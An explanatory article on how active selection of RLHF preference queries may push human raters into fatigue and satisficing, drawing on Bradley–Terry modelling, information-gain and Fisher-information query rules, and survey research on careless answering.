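# Rater fatigue and satisficing as costs of informative preference queries

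## Preference comparisons and the people who answer them

A preference query is a request to say which of two or more options is better. Developers of AI language models put such queries to people in large numbers, usually by showing them two responses to the same prompt, and train the models on the answers. The people who answer are called raters, annotators or labellers. Because answers cost money, researchers have built algorithms that choose queries so that each answer teaches the model as much as possible. This is called active selection or, in most papers, active learning. But an informative query may also be hard or tedious to answer. Raters may then tire as a session goes on (fatigue), or settle for an acceptable answer with less thought than a careful one would need (satisficing). Either could reduce the gain from choosing the queries well.

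### From one choice to a reward model

The best-known way of training on such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on good answers that people wrote. They then collect answers to preference queries and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers ask for comparisons because comparing responses is often much easier than writing them. For example, most people could pick the more tactful of two refusals, even though few could write the ideal one.

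In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who want to adjust Google's models, each training example holds only a prompt, a pair of responses and a mark for the preferred one. Liu and colleagues take their examples from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. In one, a person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that response. The training example includes the person's choice but not the reason for it, which may have been the name, the extra detail or the advice.

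To get from choices to quality scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the quality score of response A minus that of response B. The formula gives 50% if d = 0, 55% if d = 0.2, and 88% if d = 2. The predictions depend only on this difference, so adding ten points to every score would not change them, and the scores have no natural zero.

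Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 100 raters judged the same pair and 88 chose A, the best-fitting score difference would be 2. In practice a pair may get only one answer, and the reward model has to generalise from other responses with similar features. When the estimated difference is 2, an answer for B lowers it about seven times as strongly as an answer for A raises it, because the formula gives more weight to less probable answers. One careless click for B therefore takes about seven careful answers for A to offset. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the choices. Liu and colleagues show that these methods rest on the same formula, so bad answers affect them too.

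The formula allows for some noise, since even at d = 2 it predicts that 12% of answers will favor the worse option. Researchers who want to describe better and worse raters usually multiply d by a number for the rater's consistency, meaning how strongly answers follow the difference in quality. Halving this number lowers the share of answers that favor the better option from 88% to 73%. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead describe a rater who answers properly some of the time and otherwise picks at random. The share of random picks is the lapse rate, and a lapse rate of 20% would lower the 88% to 80%.

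The two descriptions differ on easy queries. At d = 10, the rater with halved consistency still picks the better response more than 99% of the time, while the one who lapses on a fifth of the queries never gets above 90%. Both descriptions usually treat reliability as fixed for each rater, but Liu and colleagues point out that the same rater may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. If reliability also drops on exactly the queries that an algorithm prefers, a fixed number will not show the drop.

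### Who answers, and why developers select the queries

Expert comparisons can be expensive. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers compare code for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through a contractor called Snorkel AI. Each engineer picks a software project from a list, requests a change, and chooses the better of two versions written by two models. Two of the engineers said they earn $280 for a task of about an hour. That fee also covers writing the request and any back-and-forth with Snorkel's reviewers. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

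Comparisons cost enough that it makes sense to choose them carefully. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that "not all pairs of responses are equally important" and aims to learn a good reward model with as few queries as possible. The pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates how good each candidate response is and how certain that estimate is, updates these estimates as answers come in, and uses them to pick the next pair. Many selection rules rank queries by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the model's uncertainty on average. Some also choose which rater to ask. But none of the scores that Liu and colleagues list includes a term for the effort of answering.

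Paid people still answer preference queries for the leading developers in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company engages through data platforms. Google's public summary of Gemini's training data (2026) also lists human-preference data. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, distinguishes crowdworkers, who are fast and cheap but vary in quality, from domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, who are good but expensive and scarce. Researchers and graduate students label smaller academic datasets.

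ChatGPT also collects comparisons from ordinary users by occasionally showing them two responses to the same question and asking which is better. Cai and Li consider this an advantage because the person who asked a question is best placed to judge the answer. But users have no reason to take care, and the company cannot insert test questions with known answers because it does not control what users ask. Cai and Li propose drawing one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Over time, attentive users should favour the stronger model, while a user who clicks at random will choose each model equally often.

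AI models, the other source of answers, are cheap and presumably do not get bored. But Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter warn that they share several biases with human respondents, including a preference for the first option, and that they can fail on subjective or ambiguous material. Using an AI model to judge near-ties may therefore replace one source of error with another.

### What a preference query shares with a survey

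There is little direct evidence on how raters behave during preference work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews the psychological strain documented in content moderation and similar jobs, but reports that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Survey methodologists, however, have studied for decades how people answer long series of questions they have little reason to care about.

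Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper that introduces survey methodology to machine-learning researchers, think experience from surveys carries over quite far to labelling. Both tasks present a question and a fixed set of answers on a screen, and both need accurate answers from the right range of people. But a survey asks many different questions and ends when they run out, while a labelling job repeats much the same question, often until the labeller chooses to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas labellers mostly judge something outside themselves, such as a photograph or a post. Survey researchers want a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while developers want patterns that predict answers to queries nobody has asked yet.

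Preference queries are more like survey questions than most labelling tasks are, because "which response is more helpful?" asks for an opinion. People often have no ready opinion, so they form one on the spot, and the wording, layout and preceding questions can all shape it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the same thing in preference data, where raters tend to judge by whichever aspect happens to stand out when each response has strengths and weaknesses.

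Survey researchers divide the process of answering a question into four steps. In a preference comparison, the rater has to understand the prompt and both responses, recall relevant knowledge, combine it into a judgement, and record that judgement with a click. A rater can skimp at any step. For one security fix, Snorkel's instructions told engineers to weigh correctness, security, reliability and maintainability, so they had to combine four criteria into a single choice between two versions. An engineer who checked only which version was shorter would produce a record of the same form.

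There is some evidence that effects known from survey research carry over to trained models. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment by Kern and colleagues (2023), who randomly assigned labellers to different versions of a screen for marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Labellers applied both labels more often when the two questions were on separate screens than when they appeared together, and models trained on the separate-screen labels did better on several measures. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report that, across five designs, the share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 52% to 59% and the share marked as hate speech from 27% to 34%. The accuracy of the resulting models varied by two or three percentage points, a respectable effect for a change of layout. However, the labellers were classifying single tweets that had not been chosen for difficulty, so the experiment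 does not test near-ties or long comparisons.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter write that "active learning considers only the model's needs, not the labelers'." They are particularly concerned about order, because an algorithm that chooses the next item removes the random ordering that survey researchers rely on. In 2024 they knew of no research that had weighed the model's need for varied data against the effect of the sequence on labellers. Labellers might become more accurate with practice, or they might get bored and put in less effort, and the studies the paper cites include support for both.

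### The argument for a hidden cost

Put together, these concerns make an argument that active selection costs more than its designers count. It has four premises:

1. Active selection sends raters more near-ties (queries whose options are almost equally good in the rater's own eyes) and more long comparisons than random selection would.
2. Such queries raise satisficing, random answers or order effects beyond the noise that the selection rule already assumes.
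3. The loss is large beside the gain that selection should bring.
4. The loss spills over to later queries.

A selection rule favours queries on which the model's prediction is close to 50%, but these are not necessarily near-ties. The responses may be about equal, or the model may have had too little relevant training data to tell them apart. For example, a reward model trained on very little legal text might give even odds to a pair in which any lawyer would spot the blunder at once. That query would be informative and also easy for a lawyer to answer.

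The second premise includes the words "beyond the noise" because the Bradley–Terry formula already predicts a coin toss when two responses are equally good, so a rater who chooses between them at random does no harm that the formula doesn't allow for. Random choices do harm when a careful reading would have found a difference. Undecided raters also do harm when they favor one position. If they pick the left-hand response 60% of the time, and one model's responses always appear on the left, the formula will give that model an advantage of 0.4 that does not exist.

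These cases are hard to tell apart from the answers alone. Cai and Li give an example in which a user picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time. The user could be paying full attention to two models of similar quality, or could be tossing a coin on four queries out of five even though one model's responses are always better.

Suppose a selected query yields twice as much information as a random one when raters answer both carefully. Shortcuts by raters would then have to destroy half of the selected query's value before random selection did equally well. Active selection can therefore be worthwhile even if it measurably lowers the quality of answers.

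Spillover from a hard query to later answers could cancel its advantage over an easy one. Suppose the hard query is worth two ordinary ones but tires the rater slightly, so that each of the next twenty ordinary answers loses 6% of its value. The total loss is 1.2 ordinary queries, which leaves the hard query with a net worth of 0.8, less than the easy one it replaced. These numbers are invented, but a similarly small loss per answer could be enough to make the hard query a worse choice, and a study that scores each query separately could miss it. Spillover would matter more for a crowdworker, who may have hundreds of queries still to answer, than for a ChatGPT user who sees a comparison only occasionally.

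## What makes a preference query informative

The argument's first premise was that active selection sends raters more near-ties and more long comparisons than random selection would. That depends on the formula used to rank the queries. Some formulas rank near-ties high and others rank them low, and researchers have called both kinds "information gain".

### Uncertain predictions and near-ties

Information gain builds on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. If the chance of answer A is p and the only alternative is B, the entropy is

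H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.53 bits when p is 88%, and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a query is the difference between two entropies:

information gain = (model's uncertainty about the answer) − (rater's own uncertainty)

The model's uncertainty is the entropy of its overall prediction. The rater's own uncertainty is the entropy that would remain in the answer if the rater's tastes were known exactly. Since they aren't, the software computes this entropy for each set of tastes the model allows and averages the results.

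Suppose a developer has two equally likely hypotheses about a rater: the rater likes brief answers, or the rater likes thorough ones. A query offers a brief response A and a thorough response B. The hypotheses predict differences in quality of the same size but in opposite directions, so the model's overall prediction is 50% whatever that size is. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these figures:

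| Difference in quality | Chance of A under each hypothesis | Model's uncertainty | Rater's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% or 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 55% or 45% | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2 | 88% or 12% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 10 | over 99.9% or under 0.1% | 1 bit | 0.001 bits | 0.999 bits |

When the difference is 0.2, an answer for A moves the developer's odds on the two hypotheses from 50:50 to 55:45. When it is 2, the same answer moves them to 88:12. A developer would need at least 66 answers to queries with a difference of 0.2 to learn as much as from one answer at a difference of 2. The developer's prediction is equally uncertain in all four rows, but in the bottom two the rater has a clear favourite and only the developer does not know which it is.

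A model can also predict a near-tie with high confidence. If hundreds of similar raters have already split evenly over two responses, every plausible hypothesis predicts 50%, and one more answer adds almost no information. Machine-learning researchers call the uncertainty that more data could remove "epistemic" and the noise that would remain "aleatoric". To separate them, software needs a range of plausible quality scores for each response, for example from several reward models trained separately. A single reward model can't separate them because it gives only one prediction, which is 50% in every row of the table.

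### Volume removal and the 4.9 m/s question

The point about easy and hard queries comes from robotics. In the experiments in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot shows a person two movements and the person picks the better one. From these choices, software estimates how much weight the person gives to features such as speed and distance from obstacles. Suppose the robot has to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one the person wants. A perfectly accurate answer to a query that compares 4.9 with 5.1 m/s would rule out half of the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 m/s would divide the range at the same point, and most people could answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example,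 with a car merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

The rule that leads to such queries is volume removal, which was popular in robotics at the time. Each hypothesis about the person starts with a share of the total probability. An answer then shrinks each share, and it shrinks most the shares of hypotheses that gave that answer a low chance. Volume removal picks the query that should remove the most probability in total. For two options, with p as the model's overall prediction, the score works out as

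volume removed = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The score is highest, at 0.5, when p is 50%. It doesn't account for the rater's uncertainty, so all four rows of the table score 0.5.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with identical options always gets the maximum volume-removal score. Under any hypothesis, a rater is equally likely to choose either of two identical movements, so any answer halves every hypothesis's share of the probability. When the software rescales the shares to add up to one, they return to their previous values. In the bottom row of the table, an answer also removes half of the probability, but nearly all of it comes from the false hypothesis. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal had worked reasonably well in practice because the search for the best-scoring query tends to get stuck on some other query before it finds an identical pair.

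Information gain gives identical options the lowest possible score. To compare the two rules, Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks: an abstract control problem, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They generated 100 artificial users with random preferences and used each rule to choose from 500,000 candidate queries. Information gain recovered the users' preferences faster in all four tasks. Users also gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random queries. The comparison with random queries counts directly against the first premise, since this active rule gave users no more trouble than random selection did. However, the artificial users chose by the kind of formula that the rule assumes.

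The researchers also recruited 15 people for the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 for a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their preferences steady. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in shuffled order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot. In those two tasks, participants also watched one movement based on each set of learned preferences, and they preferred the one from information gain.

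This is good evidence that the two rules produce queries of different difficulty for real people, but weaker evidence about the burden on raters in general, because the study with people had no random queries for comparison and its 30-question sessions were short. The researchers also shuffled the questions, so any tiredness or irritation from a hard volume-removal question could have worsened the answer to an information-gain question that followed it.

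The result also depends on the assumed model of the rater, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that the formula predicts for the rater. If a rater is half as consistent as the formula assumes, the query with a difference of 2 yields 0.16 bits instead of 0.47. The formula also treats a query as easy whenever the difference in quality is large, even if that difference is hard to find. For example, one of two long legal memos might rely on a repealed statute on its fourth page. A good reward model might put the difference at 2 and rank the query as both informative and easy, while a rater who skims the memos would see a near-tie.

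The same rule can choose quite different queries under a different assumption about raters. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) represents items and the rater's ideal as points in space, and assumes that raters tend to choose the item closer to the ideal. If the noise in their answers is constant, raters become surer as the two items move apart, so information gain favours pairs that are very far apart. Nadagouda and colleagues think this is unrealistic because people have no common ground for comparing wholly dissimilar items, so they let the noise grow with the distance between each item and the ideal.

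For example, two items lie on a line at equal distances on either side of a midpoint, and the rater's ideal is one unit from that midpoint. The noise is set so that, under either assumption, the rater picks the item closer to the ideal 88% of the time when the items are one unit from the midpoint. With constant noise, the rater picks the closer item 55% of the time when the items are 0.1 units from the midpoint and almost 100% of the time when they are 10 units from it. Under the new assumption, the rate is 63% at both of those distances, so answers are most reliable at a moderate distance.

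The method then places the midpoint at the current best estimate of the rater's ideal, which makes the model's prediction 50%, and adjusts the spacing until the rater should be as sure as possible. The model is therefore uncertain which option the rater will choose, but if the assumption is right, the pair is far from a near-tie for the rater. The formula has built into it that people falter on very dissimilar pairs, which would need separate testing for long texts.

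### Fisher information and utility balance

Survey researchers in marketing and transport faced the problem of choosing queries long before developers of language models did. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options described by listed attributes, such as the price and duration of a journey, and researchers estimate how much weight people give to each attribute. A good set of queries pins down these weights precisely. Fisher information measures how much each query contributes to that precision. With two options that differ in a single attribute, it is

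Fisher information = x² · p(1 − p)

Here x is the difference between the options on that attribute, and p is the chance that a person picks option A, given the researcher's current guess at the weight. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the options are nearly tied, but x² is zero for identical options and grows as they move apart. If the guessed weight is 1, so that the difference in quality equals x, Fisher information is 0.01 at a difference of 0.2, 0.42 at 2, and 0.005 at 10. It peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where the researcher expects 92% of people to pick the better option. Unlike information gain in the table, it falls for very easy queries, because a researcher who already roughly knows the weight learns little from an answer that everyone would give.

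When options have several attributes, two of them can differ a great deal and still be almost equally attractive. Suppose one train is an hour faster than another and costs $20 more. A traveller who values an hour at about $20 will find the choice hard, but the answer shows whether they value it at more or less than $20. This choice is much more informative than one between two nearly identical trains. It may also take more effort, because the traveller has to weigh time against money.

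When there are several weights to estimate, Fisher information becomes a table of numbers, or matrix, with a row and a column for each weight. Its inverse is the covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors in the estimated weights will be and how they move together. Rose and Bliemer (2005), in *Constructing Efficient Choice Experiments*, explain the usual way of reducing this matrix to one figure, the D-error:

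D-error = (determinant of the covariance matrix)^(1/K)

K is the number of weights. A D-optimal design is the set of queries with the lowest D-error. For given weights, the matrix does not depend on people's answers, so researchers can calculate a design's precision before showing it to anyone. Doubling the number of respondents who complete the design halves the variances.

But researchers need values for the weights in order to design the experiment that will estimate them. Many set them all to zero. Every option then has the same chance of being chosen, so the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every query and the calculation cannot favour near-ties. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, instead used reasonable guesses to look for sets of options with similar chances of being chosen, a property they call utility balance. Across five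 designs, utility balance cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The savings shrank when the guesses were badly wrong, but they remained substantial.

Huber and Zwerina traded off utility balance against three other aims: letting the attributes vary independently, showing each level of an attribute equally often, and repeating as few levels as possible within a choice. The last aim works against near-identical options, so their method favours near-ties like the one in the train example. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, later found that D-optimal designs use one attribute to adjust the chances of each answer. For instance, a researcher could raise the price of the more attractive option until the expected split is the most informative one, which need not be 50:50.

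Choice experiments therefore support the first premise better than robotics does, because their designers have sought out near-ties for good statistical reasons. But a calculation made before anyone answers cannot show whether respondents become less careful when the trade-offs are hard. Depending on the design, losing 10% to 50% of the information in each answer would cancel the gains Huber and Zwerina report.

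### What methods for language models select

Some methods for language models also explicitly select near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* calls pairs with small differences in reward "the most ambiguous; therefore, querying them is informative". The paper criticises rules based on D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design for using only the width of the range of plausible differences. Suppose the estimated difference for one pair is 2, give or take 1.5. The range is wide, but all of it is above zero, so the better response is already clear. For another pair the estimate is 0.1, give or take 0.4, so either response could be better. The paper's simpler algorithm scores each pair by the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. The scores are −0.5 and 0.3, so the algorithm sends the second pair to a rater.

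A theorem in the paper shows how much this can reduce the number of queries. In an example with 100 unrelated pairs, 99 have a true difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of 10,000 answers to identify the better response in every pair, while the new algorithm needs about 200. Roughly half of those 200 are repeated queries about the near-tie, because the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

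This advantage depends on the goal of ranking every pair correctly. The paper's argument for that goal is that a reward model should do more than pick a winner. But when two responses are almost equally good, a developer loses little by ranking them wrongly, and may not want to spend half the budget on avoiding that mistake.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use a rule that favors near-ties because it simplifies information gain. They call it Swiss InfoGain because it combines information gain with the format of a Swiss chess tournament, in which players with similar running scores meet in each round. To save computation, they approximate the gain by p(1 − p), calculated from the current ratings. This approximation leaves out the rater's own uncertainty and equals half of the volume-removal score for two options. The rule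 did very well in their simulations with 100 items, perhaps partly because a 50% prediction often just reflects ignorance at first. All items start with the same rating, so every pair is predicted to be even although the true values vary widely. As the ratings become accurate, the pairs still predicted to be even are increasingly real near-ties.

Another approach reserves human answers for uncertain predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses the language model as its own reward model. When its prediction is close to 0% or 100%, training uses the predicted answer instead of asking a rater. Raters would then see only the remaining pairs, which include near-ties and pairs that the model has not yet learned to judge. Melo et al. (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, instead select for epistemic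 uncertainty, which should steer them away from pairs that the model has already learned are near-ties. They also vary the prompts, because they found that simple estimates of this uncertainty led to redundant queries.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) selects the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward, which are the pairs on which the model is most certain. In the paper's words, the rule is to "prioritize prompt/completion pairs with higher differences". *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule the same way and found that it hardly improved on random selection. *CoAct* (2026), which uses the rule as a baseline, instead describes it as selecting the pairs on which the model is least certain. The baseline as *CoAct* describes it is close to the reverse of the published method, so *CoAct*'s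 results don't show how well that method works.

Muldrew and colleagues select confident predictions to find those that are wrong, although this would be an odd way to reduce uncertainty. They train with direct preference optimization, in which surprising answers change the model most, just as they do when developers fit a reward model. Early in training the model is often wrong, so many of its confident predictions need correcting. When the researchers examined the selected pairs afterwards, they found many confident errors, while random selection had produced a fairly even spread of predictions.

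They tested the method on two tasks, completing film reviews and summarising forum posts, with models of about 800 million parameters. After 256 answers on the film reviews, the actively trained model beat the starting model in 82% of comparisons, against 76% with random selection. After 512 answers on the forum posts, it beat human-written summaries in 60% of comparisons, against 56% with random selection. There was no clear difference after the first 128 answers, because the starting model had no information about the preferences it had to predict.

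All of these answers came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Muldrew and colleagues chose it after asking it and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Because no people judged the pairs, the experiments don't show how people would cope with the selected ones. Pairs with large predicted differences should usually include fewer near-ties, at least once the model being trained has learned something, but a badly trained model could also be confident about two equally good responses.

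For near-ties, the first premise holds for volume removal, for the p(1 − p) shortcut once the ratings are accurate, and for rules designed to settle close pairs. The opposite should be true of information gain with a sound model of the rater, and is probably true of Muldrew's rule.

### Whether any rule favours long responses

The standard versions of volume removal, information gain and Fisher information contain no term for length. If a short and a long comparison are expected to yield the same number of bits, they get the same score, even if the long one takes six times as long to read. Bıyık and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts a penalty for each query.

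A selection rule that ignores reading effort sends raters more long comparisons than random selection would only if long comparisons tend to score higher on informativeness. They might, since two long responses can differ in more ways, and a reward model may have seen fewer long responses in training. But this is a guess from the formulas, and the pattern could differ between datasets.

Besides the difference in predicted reward, Muldrew and colleagues tried ranking prompts by the entropy of the language model's responses. They estimate it by generating eight responses to a prompt, adding up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in each response, and averaging the totals. Because they do not divide by the number of tokens, this measure directly favours length, and prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher. If the model gives each token a probability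 of 50%, a response of 100 tokens scores 100 bits and a response of 400 tokens scores 400, although the model is equally unsure of every token.

The effect was probably modest for film reviews and short summaries, but it could be large in open-ended chat. Muldrew and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the entropy ranking and recommended using the difference in predicted reward alone, but Oh and colleagues kept the entropy step in their 2026 version, also without dividing by length. The difference in predicted reward may favour long responses too, since each reward is calculated from a sum over tokens, which can grow larger in a longer response.

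## Satisficing, careless answers and true indifference

The argument's second premise was that informative queries push raters into shortcuts that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for. Survey researchers have a theory about when people take shortcuts, and a small extension of the formula shows which ones would do damage.

### Krosnick's theory

Krosnick (1991) set out the theory of satisficing in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys*, taking the word from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making. The theory builds on Tourangeau and Rasinski's (1988) *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, which describes four steps in answering questions about attitudes, from understanding the question to recording a judgement.

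In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but do them less well. A rater might read both responses but stop looking for faults once the first one seems fine. In strong satisficing, people skip recall and judgement and use a shortcut to pick an answer. Krosnick lists several shortcuts, including agreeing with whatever the question asserts, saying "don't know", taking the first acceptable answer and choosing at random. The last two matter most here, because a preference query with two buttons has no assertion to agree with and no "don't know" option.

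Krosnick also proposed a formula for the chance of satisficing, which Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, reproduce:

P(satisficing) = a₁ · difficulty / (a₂ · ability × a₃ · motivation)

The a's are weights. Difficulty and motivation have no agreed units, so the formula is more of a sketch than something to calculate with, but it has testable implications. If difficulty doubles, satisficing doubles, and if motivation also halves, satisficing quadruples. A hard query should therefore increase satisficing more late in a dull session than at the start.

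A hard query might also lower the rater's motivation, which would be one way to explain the spillover in the fourth premise. *Far From Ordinary Questions*, a presidential address published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, notes that this effect of difficult tasks has received little attention.

### Whether a near-tie is difficult

The theory predicts more satisficing when any of the four steps is hard. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) includes the last step, in which people fit their judgement to the options offered.

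Some near-ties are hard only in that last step. Suppose two polite refusals differ by one adjective. The rater sees within seconds that they are equally good but has no button for a tie. More thought would not help, so tossing a coin is a sensible way to answer and loses nothing.

Other near-ties are hard in the judgement step. One response may be accurate but curt, while the other is kind but contains a small mistake. To judge them properly, the rater has to weigh kindness against accuracy. A rater who wants to avoid that work can compare them on kindness alone. This makes the choice easy, and the answer may be very consistent, but the developer learns nothing about the trade-off that made the query informative.

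Long comparisons fit Krosnick's idea of difficulty more clearly than near-ties do. The rater has to understand a lot of text and keep the first response in mind while reading the second, even if one response is much better.

Holbrook and colleagues tested part of this using 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Interviewers read two options in one order to about half of the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. The order mattered more when the question was hard to understand and when the options were full sentences. It also mattered more when the options were not mutually exclusive, as in "Is Bill Clinton trustworthy or dangerous?", where a respondent might think both or neither. That resembles a choice between two responses with different merits. But the researchers measured a question's difficulty by its number of sentences, words per sentence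 and letters per word, so their evidence is about hard wording. They did not measure how close the options were in the respondent's own view.

### How well the theory has held up

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015. Of the 78 that looked at task difficulty, 74% found that it had a statistically significant effect on answer quality. The figure was 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. Krosnick's claim that the three factors multiply had less support. Of the 64 studies that looked at more than one factor, only half reported that one changed the effect of another.

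The results also vary by shortcut. Of 33 articles on the order of the options, 22 reported at least one effect in the predicted direction and six reported at least one in the opposite direction. Of 37 on giving the same rating to every item in a list, 15 reported at least one effect in the predicted direction and 12 reported at least one in the opposite direction. Only two of the 141 studies measured random answering, probably the shortcut that developers most need to know about.

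These counts are a rough guide, because they don't show how large the effects were and journals publish significant results more readily than null ones. "Difficulty" is also a broad category. It includes 23 studies that compared ways of running a survey, such as by telephone or online, and only ten that compared simple judgements with complex ones. The theory is hard to refute because, according to Roberts and colleagues, researchers who find no effect usually conclude that their respondents were not satisficing rather than that the theory is wrong.

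At least one early result conflicts with part of the theory. *Satisficing: A Strategy for Dealing with the Demands of Survey Questions*, a report based on the General Social Survey, found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, but no more among people who considered the topic unimportant. If that holds for preference work, raters bored by a topic may not be much worse at judging it. The theory gives decent grounds for expecting order effects on queries that are hard to read, but it offers much less on near-ties and almost no evidence on raters choosing at random.

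### A response model

The shortcuts are easier to compare in one formula. Let A be the response on the left and B the one on the right:

P(A) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−(μd + b)))

As before, d is the quality of A minus the quality of B, λ is the lapse rate and μ is the rater's consistency. When raters lapse, they choose A half the time. The new term b is the position effect, which is positive when the rater favors the answer on the left. If λ = 0, μ = 1 and b = 0, the formula again reduces to Bradley–Terry.

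Coin-tossing raises λ. Skimming usually lowers μ, because the rater catches some differences and misses others. Taking the first acceptable response changes b, at least for raters who read left to right. The undecided raters in the earlier example, who favoured the left-hand response 60% of the time, have a b of 0.4. With a quality difference of 2, they pick the better response 92% of the time when it is on the left and 83% when it is on the right.

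True indifference changes none of these three numbers. It simply means that d is zero.

The formula fits some raters badly. If a rater clicks left without reading on every fifth query and answers the others properly, the lapses all go one way, but λ assumes that they split evenly. A position effect b does not describe this rater either, because the influence of b disappears when one response is far better. Another rater may judge by length instead of d, and the formula has no term for length.

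Most of the selection rules in the previous section set λ and b to zero and treat μ as constant. Suppose a rule selects two long legal memos with a quality difference of 2, but half the time raters are too bored to read them and choose at random, so λ is 0.5. Under the rule's assumptions, 88% of answers would favour the better memo, but only 69% do. If the developer initially thinks either memo is equally likely to be better, one answer moves the odds to 88:12 when they should be 69:31.

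With many answers, the software would measure the 69% accurately, but without a lapse rate it would fit a difference of 0.8 instead of 2, so the memos would look more alike than they are. A rule that favours near-ties might then send the same pair out again. Estimating a single average lapse rate would not solve this if the lapses are concentrated on long texts, because the software would correct too little for the memos and too much for everything else.

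### Four raters and three tests

A developer can repeat a query, swap the positions of the responses, or time the answer. The table shows what to expect from four raters, assuming they don't remember their earlier answers.

| Rater | Same query repeated | Positions swapped | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and finds the two equally good | Same answer about half the time | No steady favourite | Enough to read both |
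| Reads only the opening paragraphs | Usually the same answer | Usually the same response | Too short if the texts are long |
| Always takes the longer response | Same answer | Same response | Often very short |
| Always clicks left | Same answer | The other response | Often very short |

When the query is repeated, the only rater who reads everything is the least consistent, while the one who always clicks left is perfectly consistent. A developer who dismissed inconsistent raters based on this pair would keep the wrong person. Careless answers can also make a questionnaire look more reliable and valid than it is, as the title *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* states.

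Swapping the positions of the two responses identifies a rater who always clicks the left one. It does not distinguish an attentive rater who is indifferent between them from a rater who chooses at random on every query, since neither consistently favours one response. Easy queries do distinguish them, because the attentive rater picks the better response and the random rater picks it only half the time.

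Repeated and swapped pairs can't distinguish a rater who reads only the openings from one who goes by length, or either of them from a careful rater who happens to agree. The developer has to build special pairs to do that. If the longer response opens well but gives the wrong deadline in its last paragraph, a careful rater should reject it, while the other two will probably choose it. A second pair, in which the shorter response has the better opening, would separate those two. But a rater who reads every word and sincerely likes thorough answers will often agree with the one who goes by length, and on ordinary pairs the time they take may be the only difference between them.

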